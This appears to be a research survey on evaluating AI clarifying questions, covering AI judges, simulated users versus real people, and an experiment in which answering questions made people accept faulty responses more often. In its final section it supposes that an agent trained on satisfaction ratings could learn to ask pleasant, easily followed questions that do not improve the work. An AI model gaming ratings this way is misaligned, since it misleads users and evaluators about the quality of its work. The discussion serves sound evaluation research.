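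In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2025), one copy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet asks the questions, a second plays the user and a third judges the result, in 200 conversations about supply chains. The user might type "What is the forecast?" when the complete request names a product, a warehouse and a month. The judge sees the conversation and the complete request, which the agent can't see, so it can check whether the agent cleared up every missing detail and whether its final version of the request matches the complete one. It also grades the questions for relevance and clarity.

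The questions averaged 4.5 out of 5 for relevance and 4.3 for clarity, yet 13% of the conversations ended with the wrong request. For example, the agent asks which month the user is interested in, the user replies "The upcoming summer month", and the agent accepts that as final. The question is relevant and clear, so a judge that rates only the wording would have no reason to mark it down, but a judge that knows the user meant June can tell that the agent stopped too early.

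To test the judge, one of the researchers scored how completely the agent had clarified the request in 50 conversations. The correlation with the judge's scores was 0.87, out of a maximum of 1. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single rater, and a judge that scored every conversation one point too high could have the same correlation. The researchers did not make this comparison for relevance and clarity, the two grades that depend most on opinion. The judge model in HiL-Bench has the narrower task of deciding whether a question matches a registered gap. People can check these decisions more easily, as long as the list of gaps is sound.

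AI judges that grade a question's wording can also be used on real conversations, where nobody has written down what the user wanted, so it matters whether people would agree with their grades.

### A panel of simulated raters

In *AGENT-CQ*, Siro, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared how AI judges and people evaluated clarifying questions about web searches. They started with ClariQ, a dataset of search queries with human-written questions and answers, and had language models write competing questions in four ways. Three copies of GPT-4o, told to act as a strict, a typical and a lenient rater, scored every question from 1 to 10 on seven qualities, including clarity, specificity and usefulness. For a sample of 200 questions from each source, 30 crowdworkers ranked the five questions for each query from most to least helpful.

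The panel and the crowdworkers both gave first place to a method that runs GPT-4 several times with increasing randomness and keeps the best questions. Both ranked the human-written questions last. For usefulness, the panel gave the GPT-4 method's questions 8.4 and the human-written ones 4.2. The panel's three simulated raters disagreed about the order of the other sources. Their scores on most qualities were very similar, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because copies of one model are likely to share its preferences.

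Siro and colleagues also tested the questions on a search task. They gave a search program the query, the question and a simulated answer, and measured how well it ranked documents whose relevance people had already judged. They used nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results. With a ranking model based on Llama, the winning method's questions scored 0.70 and the human-written ones 0.62. With plain keyword search, the scores were 0.30 and 0.28. So the questions that the panel preferred also led to better search results, though only slightly better with keyword search.

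One likely reason is the form of the questions. About 81% of the human-written questions could be answered yes or no, while 73% of the winning method's questions offered several options. A "no" rules out very little, as in Rao and Daumé's example of asking whether someone runs one exact version of Ubuntu.

The panel's ratings may be less informative about the burden on the user. Its complexity scores were almost uncorrelated with its overall quality scores (0.08). One method that the panel rated highly produced questions averaging 24 words at a college reading level, while the human-written ones averaged 10 words at a fifth-grade level. The difference may not matter much, since reading effort only weakly predicted which conversations Zhang and colleagues' annotators found tiring.

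The panel's ratings on a second dataset, ShARC, show a more serious limit. ShARC's users ask whether they qualify for something under a set of official rules, and 87% of the human-written questions check whether the user meets a condition. The panel rated one model's questions below the human-written ones, but again rated the winning method's questions above both, even though the models behind that method had seen only the user's request, not the rules. Siro and colleagues did not test whether the questions led to correct decisions. A broad question about the user's situation can read better than "Are you over 65?" even if age alone decides the case.

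The panel's agreement with people also varied by quality. In a separate test, the panel and another group of crowdworkers compared human and simulated answers to clarifying questions, and could rate them as tied.

| Quality of the answer | Crowdworkers agreed with one another | Panel agreed with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 86% | 73% |
| Usefulness | 73% | 68% |
| Overall quality | 79% | 75% |
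| Naturalness | 89% | 53% |

The AI panel agreed with the crowdworkers on usefulness and overall quality nearly as often as the crowdworkers agreed with one another. It did much worse on naturalness, so an AI judge is a poor way to find out whether a simulated user sounds like a person.

The crowdworkers rated the simulated answers about as good as the human ones. But when Siro and colleagues paired the human-written questions with each kind of answer, the human answers led to better search results on nearly every measure. The differences were small, such as 0.296 for human answers against 0.280 for simulated ones with keyword search. This suggests that simulated answers can affect search results differently from human ones even when people rate them about as good.

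### How simulated users behave

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps airline and retail customers. Both groups dealt with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and the people played customers from written instructions.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number. The human customer types a name and postcode, and later replies "I am not sure" when asked to identify the order. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gives the name and postcode in full sentences, adds that it doesn't remember the order number, and later confirms the item, the order and the refund method in one message. The simulated customer finishes in three turns and the human in eight.

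Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Lost in Simulation* on 18 of the retail tasks, with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The table combines results from both studies. The figures from Zhou and colleagues use GPT-4o as the simulated user.

| Share of the user's messages that | Simulated user | People | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
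| Contain a polite phrase | 49.0% | 15.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Contain a polite phrase | 39.2% | 19.9% | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Suggest a different approach | 19.1% | 8.4% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Ask a question | 18.8% | 9.8% | Seshadri and colleagues |

Most of these counts are approximate because they rely on word lists. Simulated users also tended to disclose more at the start of a conversation and to include more names, numbers and addresses in each message. The people who played operators in the Ask2Decide sessions were likewise less forthcoming after a wrong plan than the default simulated user.

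These differences affect tests of clarifying questions in opposite ways. If the simulated user volunteers the order number, the agent no longer needs to ask for it, and questions look less necessary than they are. If the simulated user answers every question fully, questions look more useful than they would be with a real person. Benchmarks such as HiL-Bench prevent the first problem by revealing hidden facts only when the agent asks for them. But their simulated users still answer completely where a real user might type two words.

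### How far success rates shift

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people. It succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, reaching 77.8% with one of them. This 14-point difference is twice the largest gain that Pu and colleagues found from letting agents ask questions on TheAgentCompany tasks. The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following their role instructions, not to greater realism.

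The true gap may be larger. Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations that GPT-5 approved, to exclude participants who had played their role badly. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject unusually terse or confused customers, the remaining participants would resemble simulated users more than real customers do.

The choice of simulated user can also change an agent's success rate. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of the retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and on 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers who compare two agents using a different simulated user for each could mistake this effect for a difference between the agents.

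Average success rates can hide tasks on which simulated users make an agent look worse or better than it is with real people. Seshadri and colleagues grouped their tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. With participants in the United States, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on those it had solved in three of five runs. Part of the gain on the hardest tasks may be chance, since an agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing five runs in a row. Chance less convincingly explains the fall from 60% to 39%, although each group contained only three tasks.

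A simulated user can also represent some people better than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White American speakers of standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates with real and simulated users differed by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

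Seshadri and colleagues then read 45 failed conversations with real people and 45 with simulated users to see who had caused each failure. They blamed the real users in 62% of cases and the simulated users in 40%. People misunderstood their instructions, left things out or wrote ambiguous messages. A good clarifying question would catch some of these mistakes, so a test with simulated users can miss some of the problems such questions are meant to solve.

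Telling a simulated user to act more like a person does not always make it more realistic. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. It became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but the share of its messages expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people. Its overall similarity to people, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Researchers can also make simulated users difficult on purpose, like the vague and contradictory ones in RegretBench, but then they have to decide how difficult real users are.

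In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report more favourable evidence. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine models on mathematics problems or documents, and then had GPT-4o play the users. With basic instructions, GPT-4o was too wordy and polite. When it was also given a profile of each person, including what they knew, what they wanted and how they wrote, the rank correlation between ratings of the assistants in simulated and real conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents.

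These correlations show that simulated users can rank assistants in roughly the right order even if the scores are too high. But the correlations compare averages for 27 groups of conversations, not individual conversations, and the researchers drew each profile from the real conversation that the simulated one was meant to match. Someone building a new benchmark has no such conversations. Results also varied a great deal from person to person. When two people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant, only one reached the right answer in 35% of pairs.

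Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for a broad comparison of agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. If the agents rank in the same order with people, the simulated ranking is probably sound. For clarifying questions, the smaller set should also include runs in which the agent can't ask, so that the gain from asking can be compared too. An error that raises success equally with and without questions doesn't change that gain, but if simulated users give fuller replies than people do, they raise success only when the agent can ask, which overstates the gain.

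### What questions do to the people who answer them

Even a perfect imitation of a user's replies would not show how the user later decides whether to trust the result. *Is That Clear?* studied that decision in an experiment with 180 people. Half answered an assistant's clarifying questions before receiving its response, and the other half received the response directly.

Each person worked through three everyday decisions from a set of six, such as finding an apartment or buying a car. Every decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference the person had not yet stated. For a smart lock, one part required installation within a week and left open whether the person would install it or have someone else do it. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts, offering two options each time.

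The researchers assembled each response from prepared paragraphs, based on the preferences participants had just chosen. One of the three responses met every requirement, and the other two each broke exactly one. In the lock example, a faulty response recommended a lock that participants could install themselves, as requested, but it would take two weeks to arrive, which broke the delivery requirement. Participants could find the error by comparing the response with the list of requirements beside it. The researchers chose this kind of error after a pilot study with 21 people, in which six noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a factual error.

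Participants then chose which paragraphs they wanted changed, or said they would use the response as it was. The last three rows of the table are ratings from 1 to 7.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered to me | 4.9 | 5.4 |
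| Satisfaction with the assistant | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Usefulness of the response | 5.4 | 5.6 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the last. Answering questions raised acceptance of correct responses by 15 points, and people asked for fewer changes based on taste (in 11% of cases, compared with 19%). But it also raised acceptance of faulty responses by 13 points, so people became more willing to accept a response without getting better at telling good ones from bad.

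The location of the error made a large difference. In the group that answered questions, one of the two faulty responses had an error in a part the assistant had asked about, and the other had an error in the part the assistant had not asked about.

| | No questions | Error in a part not asked about | Error in a part asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty response accepted unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
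| Faulty paragraph kept | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Error named in a request for changes | 38% | 37% | 23% |

People accepted errors in the part that the assistant had not asked about roughly as often as they did when it asked no questions. The extra acceptance came mostly where people had just made a choice and could see that the assistant had followed it. In the sales example, a manager who chooses the fiscal quarter might see the right months and overlook that the figures include returned goods, which the request had excluded. The experiment did not test errors that contradict the person's answer, such as a fiscal report that starts in January, which people may notice more easily.

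The researchers discuss three explanations:

- In conversation, a question, an answer and a sign that the other person has taken the answer in tell both sides that they can move on. People may therefore have treated the parts they had discussed as settled.
- The paragraphs on those parts matched the person's own choice, while the paragraph on the remaining part followed an option picked at random. People may simply have looked less critically at text that suited them.
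- Having already thought about the options, people may have read the response faster. This could explain the shorter reading time, but not why they felt less need to double-check or kept more errors in the parts they had discussed.

They think the first two probably both contributed, but their design can't separate them. A third group could, if it stated its preferences in the original request and received the same tailored response without being asked any questions. The tailoring would be responsible if that group checked as little as the people who answered questions, and the act of asking would be responsible if it checked more.

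The participants were not spending their own money or moving into the apartment, and people with more at stake might check more carefully. Overall, 30% of participants named the error with questions and 38% without, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

### Why satisfaction can't be the measure

When an agent asks clarifying questions, user satisfaction ratings can't separate the benefit of a better response from the effect of feeling understood. In this experiment, both groups received two faulty responses out of three, yet the group that answered questions was more satisfied. Some of that satisfaction was deserved because the responses fitted their preferences better. But an agent trained to raise the rating could learn to ask pleasant questions whose answers it can easily and visibly follow, whether or not they improve the work.

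Users also can't mark an agent down for an error they haven't noticed. Participants rated faulty responses only 0.35 points less useful than correct ones. They were most likely to keep errors in the parts the assistant had asked about, yet they rated responses with those errors 0.28 points more useful than responses with an error elsewhere, although both kinds broke exactly one requirement.

Real conversations with an agent show a similar mismatch. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failures. Some of these were marked as failures because of known faults in the benchmark, and a customer may be content with a solution the check doesn't allow. But a customer also can't see whether the agent has changed the right record in the company's database.

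Having a model fill in the satisfaction survey adds another error, because it can make conversations look more pleasant than customers found them. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as people, it scored the agent 1.11 points higher on how human it seemed, on a three-point scale, and 0.83 points higher on whether they would use it again, on a five-point scale. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

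Planting errors, as the researchers did here, gives a more direct measure. An evaluator could put a known mistake into the sales report, have only some managers answer questions first, and count how many reports go out with the mistake still in them. In the same experiment, the evaluator could count how many correct reports the managers send without needless changes, which is where good questions should save them time.
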